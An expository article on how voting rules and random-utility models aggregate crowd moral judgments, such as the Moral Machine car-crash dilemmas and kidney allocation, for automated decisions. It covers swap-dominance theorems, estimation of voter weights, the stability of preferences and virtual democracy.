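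In the first step, these voters move Couple up until it is directly below Athlete. Only the five who rank Athlete over Wall over Couple need to change their rankings. Couple was winning and has moved up, so by monotonicity it still wins and Athlete still loses.

The second step moves Athlete down to Couple's original position. Athlete must still lose. If moving down had made it a winner, then by monotonicity it would still win after moving back up, but it lost in that higher position.

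The first row now has 15 and 20 voters, the second has 5 and 10, and the third has 4 and 6. These are the original numbers with Athlete and Couple exchanged. Couple won the original election, so Athlete must win this one because the rule is anonymous and neutral. But Athlete lost it, so the rule cannot exist.

The same argument works with any number of alternatives. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, it covers plurality, the Borda count and every other rule that gives fixed points for each place on a ballot, as well as Copeland's rule, maximin and Bucklin. Maximin picks the alternative whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. Bucklin's rule picks the alternative that needs the fewest places from the top of the ballots to reach a majority.

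The lemma allows ties. If one voter prefers Wall to Athlete and another prefers Athlete to Wall, any single winner would favour one voter or one alternative, so an anonymous and neutral rule must return both. A rule that declared all alternatives tied in every election would also satisfy the lemma, but it would be useless.

### Why the highest score comes out on top

The remaining step is to show that the summary model's ballots have this regular pattern. The 60 ballots above come from a Plackett-Luce model, the other standard random-utility model. It differs from the Thurstone-Mosteller model only in the shape of its noise, which follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. With this noise, the probability of a ranking has a simple formula. Each alternative has a strength that grows with its mode utility. Each place on a ballot, starting from the top, goes to one of the remaining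 alternatives with probability proportional to its strength.

In the example, the strengths are 3 for Athlete, 2 for Couple and 1 for Wall. Athlete comes first with probability 3/6, and Couple then comes second with probability 2/3, because the remaining strengths are 2 and 1. The ranking Athlete, Couple, Wall therefore has probability 1/3, or 20 voters in 60. The ranking Couple, Athlete, Wall has probability 2/6 times 3/4, which is 1/4, or 15 voters in 60. Both calculations multiply the strengths 3 and 2, and they differ only in the total strength left after first place, which is 3 if Athlete is first and 4 if Couple is. Putting the stronger alternative first leaves a smaller total to divide by, so that ranking is more common.

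The Thurstone-Mosteller model has no such formula, so Noothigattu and colleagues compare the totals that the alternatives receive after the model has added its noise. Let μ_a and μ_b be the mode utilities of a and b, and take any two totals, u and a lower one, v. The probability density for a to get u and b to get v, divided by the density for the reverse, is

exp(2(μ_a − μ_b)(u − v)).

If a has the higher mode utility, both differences are positive and the ratio is greater than 1. The voter from the opening crash scores Athlete at −0.3 and Couple at −0.6. For totals of 0 and −1, the ratio is e^0.6, so Athlete getting 0 and Couple getting −1 is about 1.8 times as likely as the reverse.

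Each combination of totals that produces a ranking with a above b has a counterpart, with the totals of a and b exchanged, that produces the ranking with a and b exchanged. The noise is independent across alternatives, so the other alternatives contribute the same factor to both probabilities. Each combination is therefore at least as probable as its counterpart, so the first ranking is at least as probable as the second. A similar calculation works for Gumbel noise.

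Under both models, then, a swap-dominates b exactly when a's mode utility is at least as high as b's. Goibert, Clémençon and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions*, call this pattern complete consensus and note that it also holds for the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it orders differently from one central ranking.

The main theorem, 4.7, now has a short proof. Suppose that swap-dominance places all alternatives in a single order, with ties allowed, and that a voting rule respects swap-dominance. The rule must pick at least one alternative, and if it picks any other than the top one, it must also pick the top one, which swap-dominates all the others. The top alternative therefore always wins or ties for the win. Theorem 4.1 applies this to the Thurstone-Mosteller and Plackett-Luce models, where the alternative with the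 highest mode utility is a winner under every anonymous, monotonic and neutral rule. For a dilemma with ten alternatives, the car can compute ten scores instead of the shares of 3,628,800 rankings.

The proof does not require the mode utility to be a weighted sum of features. The theorem would still hold if a neural network supplied the scores, as long as each alternative had independent noise of the same size.

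That condition on the noise rules out vote splitting between similar candidates, a familiar problem in elections. Suppose the car can swerve onto either of two paths, both of which hit the athlete, and each path scores 0.1 higher than hitting the couple. The Thurstone-Mosteller model draws separate noise for each path, so each path comes first on about 35 percent of ballots and hitting the couple on about 29 percent. Plurality therefore picks a path. But voters who see no difference between the paths would rank them next to each other. Then hitting the couple comes first on 46 percent of ballots, and the two paths split the other 54 percent. Plurality now picks hitting the couple, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule still pick a path.

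### Removing a losing option

Noothigattu and colleagues used the same method to prove that the system's choices are consistent across dilemmas. They call a voting rule stable, under a given model of preferences, if, whenever some alternatives are removed and at least one winner remains, the new winners are exactly the old winners that remain. The Borda count lacked this property in the election with 19 voters, where Couple won until Wall was removed and then lost to Athlete. A car using such a rule could switch from one victim to another because its sensors had ruled out a third option, even though it would not have chosen that option.

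The 2018 paper shows the problem with five alternatives and two equally large camps. One camp ranks them x, u, v, y, w, and the other ranks them y, w, x, u, v. With one ballot per camp, the Borda count gives these points:

| | x | y | u | w | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five alternatives | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| After removing u and v | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | – |

Removing u and v changes the winner from x to y. The first camp still prefers x to y and the second still prefers y to x, but the first camp had ranked u and v between x and y, which gave x a three-point lead over y on each of its ballots. The winner also changes from x to y under Copeland's rule. With all five alternatives, x has two victories, over u and v, and y has one, over w. Without u and v, x has no victories and y still has one.

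Neither rule can do this to the summary model's ballots. Both satisfy a stricter version of respect for swap-dominance, under which b cannot win or tie for first if a swap-dominates b and b does not swap-dominate a. For the Borda count, the proof again pairs each ranking with its exchanged partner. In each pair, a's lead over b is the surplus of voters multiplied by the number of places between a and b. In the election with 60 voters, Athlete's lead over Couple is 5 × 1 from the first row, 5 × 2 from the second and 2 × 1 from the third, for a total of 17 points, which is the difference between their Borda scores of 81 and 64. Under Copeland's rule, a beats every opponent that b beats and also beats b, so a has at least one more victory.

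Under both rules, the winners are therefore exactly the alternatives with the highest mode utility. An alternative's mode utility depends only on its own features, so removing a loser leaves the other scores unchanged and the same alternative stays on top (Theorem 4.12).

The theorem omits plurality because plurality can be unstable under the more general conditions of Theorem 4.7. Noothigattu and colleagues give a profile in which 35 percent of voters rank a > b > c, 35 percent b > a > c, 10 percent a > c > b, 10 percent b > c > a, and 10 percent c > a > b. Here a swap-dominates b, but a's advantage comes only from the ballots that rank c first, which plurality counts only for c. So a and b tie with 45 percent each. If c drops out, a wins alone with 55 percent.

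This cannot happen in the 2018 system itself. Under Thurstone-Mosteller noise, if a has a higher mode utility than b, every ranking with a above b is strictly more common than the same ranking with a and b swapped, including the rankings that begin with a. The alternative with the highest mode utility is therefore ranked first more often than any other, so plurality is stable as well.

### Disagreement that averaging removes

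All these theorems concern ballots generated by the summary model, not ballots cast by voters. The model describes the population as a single set of scores plus noise, as if everyone held the same opinion and departed from it only by chance. Such a population never produces a majority cycle. *Label Ranking with Abstention* (2011) proves that pairwise majorities always form a consistent order under the Plackett-Luce and Mallows models. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, too, the majority always favours the alternative with the higher mode utility.

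Real voters have no such limits. *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* (2018) recounts David McGarvey's 1953 theorem that any pattern of majorities between pairs, including cycles, can arise from enough voters whose individual rankings are all consistent.

Suppose 300 voters are split into three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle. The table gives each group's mode utilities and the ballots that the Thurstone-Mosteller model predicts from them, rounded to whole voters. W, A and C stand for Wall, Athlete and Couple.

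| Group of 100 | Wall | Athlete | Couple | Predicted ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.3 | 4 | 0 | 90 W-A-C, 10 A-W-C |
| Second | 0 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 60 A-C-W, 40 A-W-C |
| Third | 4 | 0 | 8 | 100 C-W-A |
| Average | 3.1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | |

Wall beats Athlete by 190 votes to 110, Athlete beats Couple by 200 to 100, and Couple beats Wall by 160 to 140. The voting rules give different results for this electorate. Athlete wins under plurality with 110 first-place votes. Wall wins the Borda count with 330 points, against 310 for Athlete and 260 for Couple. Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie, because each alternative wins one pairwise contest. No alternative swap-dominates all the others, so Theorem 4.7 does not apply.

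This conflict does not arise in the 2018 system, because the system first averages the voters into a summary model. Wall has the highest average, so every rule that Theorem 4.1 covers would accept Wall on the summary model's ballots. In that model, 64 percent of voters prefer Wall to Couple, although a majority of the 300 original voters prefer Couple.

The averages also depend on differences in scores that barely affect the ballots. Almost everyone in the second group ranks Athlete first, so if the group scored Athlete at 6.25 instead of 4.25, its ballots would stay almost the same. But Athlete's average would rise to about 3.4, and all the rules would accept Athlete. The theorem makes the choice among these voting rules unimportant only once the designer has chosen to average, and in a case like this one the decision to average determines who dies.

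When voters split into two opposed camps, the summary model can also produce rankings that no voter holds. Suppose that half the voters rank Wall over Athlete over Couple, the other half hold the reverse ranking, and both sides feel equally strongly. The three averages are then equal, and the summary model makes all six rankings equally common, so two thirds of its ballots are rankings that nobody holds. *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026) reports a similar effect when a single Plackett-Luce model is fitted to two camps with reversed rankings. A Plackett-Luce model has only one peak, so the best fit puts substantial probability on rankings that lie between those of the two camps.

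Such conflicts may be rare in the Moral Machine data, where the averaged weights gave the same winner as a Borda count over the voters' own models in 95 to 98 percent of test dilemmas. However, that test used only the Borda count, so it doesn't show how often plurality or Copeland's rule would have given a different winner from the same voters.

Averaging also lets the system avoid the limits set by Arrow's theorem, which applies to methods that combine rankings and must work for every possible profile. The summary model generates only a narrow class of profiles, in which majority preferences never form a cycle. The step that produces the model combines scores rather than rankings, so it uses the size of the gaps between each voter's scores, which methods covered by the theorem cannot use.

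### Weaker kinds of dominance

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, asked how much of this agreement survives if swap-dominance gives way to something less demanding. Rahwan is also an author of the 2018 paper. They studied two weaker relations, and swap-dominance implies both:

- **Majority dominance:** at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a.
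- **Position dominance:** for every place on the ballot, at least as many voters rank a in that place or higher as rank b there or higher.

Neither majority preference nor position-dominance implies the other. If two voters rank a over b over c and a third ranks b over c over a, a majority prefers a to b. But all three voters place b in their top two and only two place a there, so a does not position-dominate b.

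Most rules do not respect majority dominance on every profile, because majority preferences can form cycles. For example, suppose three voters rank five alternatives a-b-c-d-e, e-d-a-c-b and b-c-d-e-a. Two of them prefer a to b, but b alone wins under Dodgson's rule. This rule picks the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours on the ballots to beat every other alternative. Here b needs only one swap, with a on the first ballot. Fioravanti and colleagues show that six other established rules sometimes pick b without a even though a majority-dominates b. In their example for two of the six, voters are evenly split between a and b, which also counts as majority dominance. Position dominance never produces a cycle, and every rule that gives fixed points for each place respects it, but it leaves many pairs of alternatives unranked.

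The rules behave much better when a model of preferences places all alternatives in a single order. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that if the model orders them by majority dominance, eight rules, including Dodgson's, pick exactly the alternatives that beat or tie every other. The result covers some rules that the 2018 lemma does not, such as Nanson's, which repeatedly removes the alternatives with below-average points. Lemma 4.4 does not apply to Nanson's rule because the rule can violate monotonicity. If the model instead orders all alternatives by position dominance, every rule that gives fewer points for each lower place picks the top alternative in that order.

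Stability needs an extra condition under position dominance, because the order can change when an alternative is removed. If one voter ranks a over b over c and another ranks b over c over a, b is ahead of a, since both voters place b in their top two. Without c, a and b are tied. Fioravanti and colleagues therefore require the order to be the same for every set of alternatives, and prove that rules that strictly follow such an order are stable. Their illustration, a car that should make the same decision with three passengers as with two, does not match this definition of stability, which is about removing a whole alternative, because removing a passenger changes an alternative's features and so its score.

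They also extend the results to other kinds of noise, including Poisson, gamma and binomial distributions. In these families, the ratio that decides whether a dominates b has the form

exp((η(μ_a) − η(μ_b))(T(u) − T(v))),

where η and T are functions that depend on the distribution. The winner is the alternative with the best value of one parameter, which can be the lowest value. With gamma noise of fixed shape, for instance, the alternative with the lowest rate wins. The argument requires T to increase with the total. Their lemma states this as a condition, but the proof treats it as automatic, and it does not hold for the whole exponential family to which these distributions belong. If all alternatives had normal noise around the same mean and differed only in variance, T(u) would be u² (for a mean of zero), which falls as u rises towards zero.

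Fioravanti and colleagues argue that the chosen alternative is justified because the different notions of dominance agree, and that a designer can cite the good properties of all these voting rules as reasons for a decision. But for the noise models, the proof first establishes swap-dominance and then derives the two weaker relations from it, so their agreement adds no independent support. The agreement follows from the assumption that the population is one set of scores plus independent noise.

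Without that assumption, the two weaker relations can give different winners, as in an example that Fioravanti and colleagues take from earlier work. Four voters rank a over b over c, two rank b over a over c, three rank b over c over a, and two rank c over a over b. Alternative a wins by majorities, since it beats both b and c by 6 votes to 5. But b wins by positions, because five voters rank it first and nine rank it in their top two, compared with four and eight for a. Copeland's rule and Dodgson's rule therefore pick a, while plurality and the Borda count pick b.

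## How well a few answers capture a person's moral preferences

The theorems about voting rules take the voters' weights as given. In the 2018 system, software had to estimate 23 weights for each voter from about 14 pairwise comparisons, and the vote can only be as good as those estimates.

### Many weights fit the same answers

When a voter gives fewer answers than there are weights to estimate, some weight vector usually fits all the answers, and the maximum-likelihood estimate then grows without limit. The answers also don't determine the direction of the weight vector. Suppose alternatives have only three features, the numbers of children, adults and dogs killed, and a voter answers two questions, choosing to kill a dog rather than a child and a dog rather than an adult. The weights −3, −2 and −1 fit both answers, and so do −2, −3 and −1, but the first set implies killing an adult rather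 than a child, and the second implies the opposite.

If the software starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them step by step to raise the likelihood, it finds neither of these. Each answer lowers the rejected victim's weight and raises the dog's by the same amount, so the weights end up in the proportion −1, −1, 2. This model fits both answers perfectly but predicts that the voter would rather kill two dogs than one. Wang and colleagues' limit on the total size of the weights would not help, because the best fit within that limit assigns the whole total to the dog as a positive weight. A third question, about killing one dog or two, would correct the mistake. But a model with 23 weights can contain many such mistakes, and a session ends after 13 questions.

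### Tests with invented voters

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. Each voter compared random pairs of alternatives, and the software fitted weights to the answers. The researchers then applied the Borda count to the rankings predicted from the true weights and to those predicted from the fitted weights, and recorded how often the winner was the same.

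| Features | Voters | Alternatives | Correct winner, 30 comparisons per voter | Correct winner, 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 74.6% | 88.2% |
| 10 | 40 | 5 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 10 | 20 | 3 | 88.8% | 93.5% |

The second row is closest to the Moral Machine in number of features. With 20 features and 30 comparisons, twice as many as a typical visitor made, the fitted weights gave the wrong winner in a quarter of the dilemmas. But the real system had far more voters, and the third row shows that more voters help.

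The simulated voters were also easier to learn from than real people. Their true scores were weighted sums of exactly the features in the model, and their choices rarely contradicted those scores. With 10 features, the scores of two random alternatives typically differ by about 5, while the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1. These voters pick the lower-scoring alternative in only about 6 percent of comparisons.

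### Using other people's answers

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used everyone's answers to help estimate each person's weights. They assumed that the weights of people in the same group, such as a country, come from a common normal distribution:

β_i ~ Normal(β_group, Σ).

Here β_group holds the group's average weights, and Σ describes how much members differ on each feature and which opinions tend to go together. The method estimates both, along with each member's weights. The probability of choosing an alternative follows a logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which has nearly the same shape as Φ.

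Suppose that a voter's own answers suggest a weight of −3 for a child's death, but there are so few of them that this estimate has a variance of 4. In the voter's group, the weights average −1 with a variance of 1. If both distributions are normal, the best combined estimate divides each number by its variance before averaging:

(−3/4 − 1/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = −1.4.

The estimate has moved most of the way to the group's average, which statisticians call shrinkage. If more answers reduced the variance of the voter's own estimate from 4 to 1/4, the result would be −2.6. Shrinkage also keeps the weights finite, because very large weights are improbable under the common distribution even if they fit all of a voter's answers.

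Σ helps predict a voter's answers to questions they never saw. If people who protect babies usually protect pregnant women too, a voter's answer about a baby also changes the estimate for pregnant women.

Kim and colleagues also reduced the number of weights by converting each outcome from a list of 24 entries, which includes the counts of the 20 character types, into 18 abstract features such as female, old and doctor. A female doctor counts towards both female and doctor, so a voter's answers about other women help to predict how that voter would treat her. The model therefore has a single weight for gender, which the 2018 system lacks.

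They tested the model on people drawn from a sample of 10,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, in groups of 4 to 128. They fitted it to each person's first eight answers and predicted the next five. For comparison, they also fitted three simpler models:

- one set of weights for everybody, on the original characters
- one set of weights for everybody, on the abstract features
- separate weights for each person on the abstract features, with no link between people

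The full model predicted better than the other three. It improved as the groups grew, as did the two models with one set of weights for everybody. The model with separate weights for each person did not improve, because it does not use other people's answers. That model is the closest of the three to the 2018 learning step, although it starts from a fixed distribution that discourages very large weights. Noothigattu and colleagues cite this work as a way to ease their shortage of data.

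The test measured predictions of individual answers, not of collective decisions. If a system averages the weights, much of the individual detail will disappear anyway, since the average of the shrunken weights is close to β_group. The detail matters more if each voter model casts its own ballot, but then shrinkage causes a problem. If most of a group would save the young and a minority would save the old, the method pulls its estimates for the minority towards the majority, because a normal distribution has only one peak. The pull is strongest for people who have given few answers.

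### Asking the same question again

More answers help only if a person has a fairly stable preference to learn. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions a day on ten days over two weeks. Six pairs of patients were repeated in every session, with the order of the patients and their features changed so that people would be less likely to notice.

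The first study described patients by four features, including past crimes and alcohol use, and the second by five, including years on the waiting list and obesity. The analysis excludes people who gave fewer than 300 answers, which leaves 19 of the 30 recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second.

For one pair in the second study, participants chose between an underweight patient who would gain 10 years of life and an obese patient who would gain 20. The first had waited longer and had an elderly dependent, while the second would be able to work more hours. Each participant saw the pair 20 times. Across all participants, the first patient was chosen 52.9 percent of the time. On average, each participant gave their own more frequent answer 86.4 percent of the time, compared with about 59 percent expected from coin tosses.

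Stability was similar for the other two controversial pairs in the second study, at 85.8 and 87.9 percent. It was at least 99 percent for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In the second study, participants saw a window where they could confirm each choice or go back, and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of cases. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice.

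Close calls are a better explanation for unstable answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's answers and found that answers on the controversial pairs were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). Part of this correlation may come from the fitting itself, because the weights depend partly on the repeated answers. If a participant wavers between two patients, the fitted weights will tend to give those patients similar scores.

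The Thurstone-Mosteller model predicts such wavering, so it is not evidence against the model. Under the model, a voter with a score gap of 1.1 between two alternatives chooses the preferred one about 86 percent of the time. Day-to-day changes in the weights themselves would be a more serious problem, because we could not then predict from a single session what the voter will think later.

To look for such changes, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. As a benchmark, they did the same with answers from a fixed rule. The table shows the average agreement between random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees.

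| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same participant, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different participants, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Fixed rule, different sets of questions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Even models fitted to the fixed rule's answers disagreed on more than a tenth of the pairs, so 60 answers were too few to recover a perfectly consistent policy with only four or five features. Agreement was lower still for real participants, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But a participant with constant weights would also score lower than the fixed rule if their answers included some random noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines this distinction, also using pairs of kidney patients.

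They also found it surprising that people agreed with themselves only about 6 percentage points more than with others. But the comparison is uneven, because each model in the table's first row is based on one session and each model in the second row on up to ten. The extra data make the second row's models more precise, which probably makes the difference between people look smaller than it is.

Findings about kidney patients may not carry over to car-crash victims, and the participants who stayed for two weeks were probably more diligent than visitors to a website. But Boerstler and colleagues cite similar figures from a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their judgment on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

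### People who cannot decide

Both the Moral Machine and this kidney study required an answer to every question. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) proposed models of people who would sometimes rather not choose. In one family, a person is undecided when the difference between the two patients' scores, |β·a − β·b|, is below some threshold. In another, a person is undecided when both scores are high or when both are low. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) turned these ideas into answer options for a test of language models: "Both patients are too similar", "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "Neither patient deserves the kidney".

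The reason for a voter's indecision affects what a model should learn from it. Suppose a voter scores two patients at 5 and 3 and thinks anyone above 2 deserves a kidney. If required to choose between them, this voter may pick at random. Under the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a voter with a gap of 2 would choose the first patient 98 times in 100. Fitting the model to random answers would shrink the estimated gap to nearly zero, which would distort its predictions for patients about whom the voter has a firm opinion.

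An undecided voter could also count as half a vote for each side or as no vote at all. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients still care which of them is chosen, even if the person deciding is indifferent.

### Choosing more informative questions

Active learning chooses each question based on the voter's earlier answers, whereas the Moral Machine generated its dilemmas without regard to them. If the answers so far make it nearly certain that a voter would kill a cat to save five people, asking about it adds little. Dilemmas where the voter could go either way reveal more about the weights, but people's answers to them are also the least stable.

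*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compares two active learning methods with random questions, using simulated people who answered up to 50 questions. One method asks about the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate of the person's preferences. The other, which is Bayesian, asks the question expected to reduce uncertainty about those preferences the most.

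When people had fixed weights and only their answers were noisy, the Bayesian method did better than asking random questions even at high noise levels, and at one of them it was ahead after only 20 questions. But when each person's weights varied randomly from question to question, neither active method had an advantage at almost any noise level.

The researchers also simulated people who change their minds once, for example by starting to decide based on a single feature. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered. If the person adopted completely new weights, it outperformed random questions again within 20 questions of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. These methods choose questions based on earlier answers, which no longer describe the person.

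A third set of simulations gave simulated people preferences that no weighted sum can represent. Some followed a short decision tree, such as one that gave priority to patients over 50 regardless of exact age. Others gave a patient's dependents more weight if the patient was young, or used information that the model lacked. The more a person's way of deciding differed from a weighted sum, the less active learning helped, because it chose questions on the assumption that the person used one.

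### How people describe their own decisions

Real people often decide in these ways. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 members of the American public considered who should receive a kidney and explained their choices. Ten of them used thresholds or otherwise gave a feature weight that was not proportional to its size. Many simplified the decision by ignoring some features, or gave each patient points for favourable attributes and compared the totals.

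Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of some judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decisions. These numbers are too small to estimate how common such behavior is, and people's explanations may not match how they decide. But the interviews suggest that some of the apparent noise in people's answers comes from their working out what they think. Keswani and colleagues want a model to capture people's considered rules but not their mistakes in applying them. The two are difficult to tell apart from a list of choices without reasons.

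When a voter changes their mind in an interview, the designer of a vote also has to decide which opinion to count. If the vote is meant to find the best answer, the later, more considered opinion should probably count. But nearly all the Moral Machine data are first reactions, because the average visitor answered about one session's worth of questions.

### Errors that more voters do not remove

Noothigattu and colleagues believe that much of the noise in individual answers cancels out when the system combines the voters. Their simulation supports this for independent errors. When they doubled the voters from 20 to 40, the share of wrong winners from 30 comparisons fell from 15.7 to 10.7 percent. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so doubling the voters should divide it by about 1.4, which is close to the observed drop.

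Changeable answers can leave a small panel's preference uncertain, but a crowd as large as the Moral Machine's largely solves this problem if people waver independently of one another. Boerstler and colleagues argue that when the vote in their kidney data is as close as 52.9 percent, individual instability makes it hard to be certain which patient the group prefers. If each of the 52 participants had answered only once, their wavering alone would typically have moved the result by about 4 percentage points, more than the 2.9 points by which the first patient exceeded half. With 1.3 million equally changeable voters, the typical movement would be about 0.03 points.

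Averaging across voters does not correct for weights that some voters' answers leave undetermined. Suppose that every voter would give the death of a pregnant woman an extra weight of −1, beyond what any character's death counts for, but half of the voters never saw a dilemma that would reveal this. If the software starts from zero, the extra weight stays at zero for those voters. Even if the estimate is exactly right for everyone else, the average is −0.5. Adding more voters who see the same mix of dilemmas does not change this, so the system undervalues characters that appear rarely. The method of Kim and colleagues would largely correct this error because it fills the gaps with the group's average instead of zero.

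Errors are harder to correct when voters share a way of thinking that the model cannot represent. Suppose that every voter gives a patient 1 point for having dependents, no matter how many. The true values for zero, one, two and three dependents are then 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the best-fitting straight line rises by 0.3 per dependent. Suppose also that one patient has a single dependent, while another has none but would gain extra years of life that every voter values at half a point. All the voters would choose the first patient, by 1 point to 0.5, but the model would choose the second, by 0.5 to 0.3. Adding more voters who think this way would not change the model's choice.

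A common distribution of weights does not help here, because the group's average has the same fault. The model needs another feature, such as whether a patient has any dependents at all. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) describes a way to look for such improvements and applies it to the Moral Machine data. The method uses complex machine-learning models, which predict well but explain little, to guide step-by-step revisions of a simpler, interpretable model. It requires pooling many people's answers, so it is best suited to finding habits that many voters share. A threshold that only one voter uses would still be hard to detect from 13 answers.

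## Voting anew on every decision, known as virtual democracy

Virtual democracy models each voter separately and holds a new election for every decision, using the models' predictions as votes. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, developed the approach with a non-profit organisation that distributes donated food. Each donation has to be assigned to a food pantry or housing authority. The voters are donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, each of whom answered about 100 pairwise comparisons. The models predict how each voter would rank all the possible recipients, of which there can be hundreds, and a voting rule combines these rankings into one.

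### One ballot per voter

In the 2018 system, one voter who preferred b by 3 could outvote two who each preferred a by 1. In virtual democracy, the three voters' models cast two ballots for a and one for b, so a wins however strongly the one voter prefers b.

Kahng and colleagues use one predicted ranking per voter, which can also give a different result from the mean profile, where each model's ballot is split according to the probabilities of the rankings. If two voters prefer a by 0.1 and a third prefers b by 1, a wins by two ballots to one, although the mean profile gives b 59 percent. A voter with a slight preference counts as much as one with a strong preference. This is also true in ordinary elections, but there voters fill in their own ballots. Here, a gap of 0.1 may be smaller than the error in the fitted weights, so the whole ballot may go to the wrong alternative.

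Consulting every model takes more computation than using a single model. With 1.3 million separate models, the car in the 2018 system would do about 90 million multiplications to compare three alternatives instead of 69, and it would have to store 30 million weights instead of 23. The food system uses seven features, so 100 voters and 300 possible recipients would require 210,000 multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. Kahng and colleagues say they consult each model because there are few voters and no time pressure.

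The predicted ballots still show when voters are split into opposed camps, which averaging hides. But the designer must again choose a voting rule, because the theorem that made this choice unimportant applies only to ballots from a single summary model.

Keeping ballots separate also makes it possible to show how each group ranked an option. In the food system, clicking on a recommended organisation shows the average rank that each of the four groups gave it, according to their models. It also shows the organisation's notable features, such as being eighth in driving distance. Volunteers' preferences can't be recovered from an averaged model, because it no longer distinguishes them from donors' preferences. But a designer can publish averaged weights once, and anyone can check every later decision against them. To check a decision in a virtual democracy, an outsider would need all the voters'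 models, which may reveal opinions the voters want to keep private.

### Mallows noise

Because predicted ballots are sometimes wrong, Kahng and colleagues ask which voting rules are likely to give the same result on the predicted ballots as on the voters' true rankings. They assume that the prediction errors follow a model that the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. In this model, the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order. The parameter φ ranges from near 0, where the predictions are almost perfect, to 1, where every ranking is equally likely.

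Suppose that a voter's true ranking is Wall, Athlete, Couple and that φ is ½. The six possible predictions then have these probabilities:

| Predicted ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, Athlete, Couple | 0 | 8/21 |
| Athlete, Wall, Couple | 1 | 4/21 |
| Wall, Couple, Athlete | 1 | 4/21 |
| Athlete, Couple, Wall | 2 | 2/21 |
| Couple, Wall, Athlete | 2 | 2/21 |
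| Couple, Athlete, Wall | 3 | 1/21 |

Adding up the rows gives a probability of 14/21 that the prediction ranks Wall above Athlete and 16/21 that it ranks Wall above Couple. Errors are most common between neighbours in the true ranking, which the prediction orders correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ).

Researchers usually apply the Mallows model to many people trying to identify one true ranking. In virtual democracy, each voter has their own true ranking, and the noise represents the learning algorithm's mistakes. Kahng and colleagues consider the model an unusually good fit, because the algorithm learns from pairwise comparisons and Mallows noise depends only on the number of pairs in the wrong order.

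Mallows noise fits less well in another respect because it depends on rank order and ignores scores. If a voter scores the first recipient far above the second, and the second barely above the third, a learned model will put the second and third in the wrong order much more often than the first and second, whereas Mallows noise swaps both pairs equally often.

To choose a realistic φ, Kahng and colleagues start from the accuracy of the food models, which predicted about 90 percent of comparisons correctly. If every comparison had been between neighbours, φ would be 1/9, and the models would almost never confuse alternatives that are far apart. The researchers therefore suppose that the typical comparison is between a voter's first choice and the alternative in place κ. Its accuracy is then

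κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1)).

With κ = 10, an accuracy of 90 percent implies that φ is about 0.71.

*Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) warns experimenters that the meaning of φ also depends on the number of alternatives. A φ of ½ puts about 30 percent of pairs in the wrong order with three alternatives, but only 5 percent with 40. With 40 alternatives, the food models' accuracy of 90 percent corresponds to a φ of about 0.7.

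### Why a large Borda lead survives

Theorem 1 is the main positive result. Suppose that on the true ballots, alternative x's average Borda score per voter is at least 2s points higher than alternative y's. For any accuracy above one half and any small ε, there is a constant T such that if s is at least Tκ log κ, the Borda count on the predicted ballots also ranks x above y with probability at least 1 − εⁿ, where n is the number of voters. The chance of a mistake therefore shrinks exponentially as voters are added.

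The proof first considers a single ballot, where the probability that Mallows noise lowers an alternative by s or more places is at most φ^s/(1 − φ). When φ = ½, the probability of a drop of ten or more places is at most 1/512.

Each place is worth one Borda point, so x can lose s points on average only if its drops on all n ballots add up to at least ns places. The errors on different ballots are independent, which means that their probabilities multiply. Any particular way of spreading ns places over the ballots has a probability of at most φ^(ns)/(1 − φ)ⁿ. There are many such ways, but once s is large enough, φ^(ns) shrinks faster than their number grows. Counting them gives an upper limit on the probability that x loses s points on average:

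(2e · (n + ns − 1)/(n − 1) · φ^s/(1 − φ))ⁿ.

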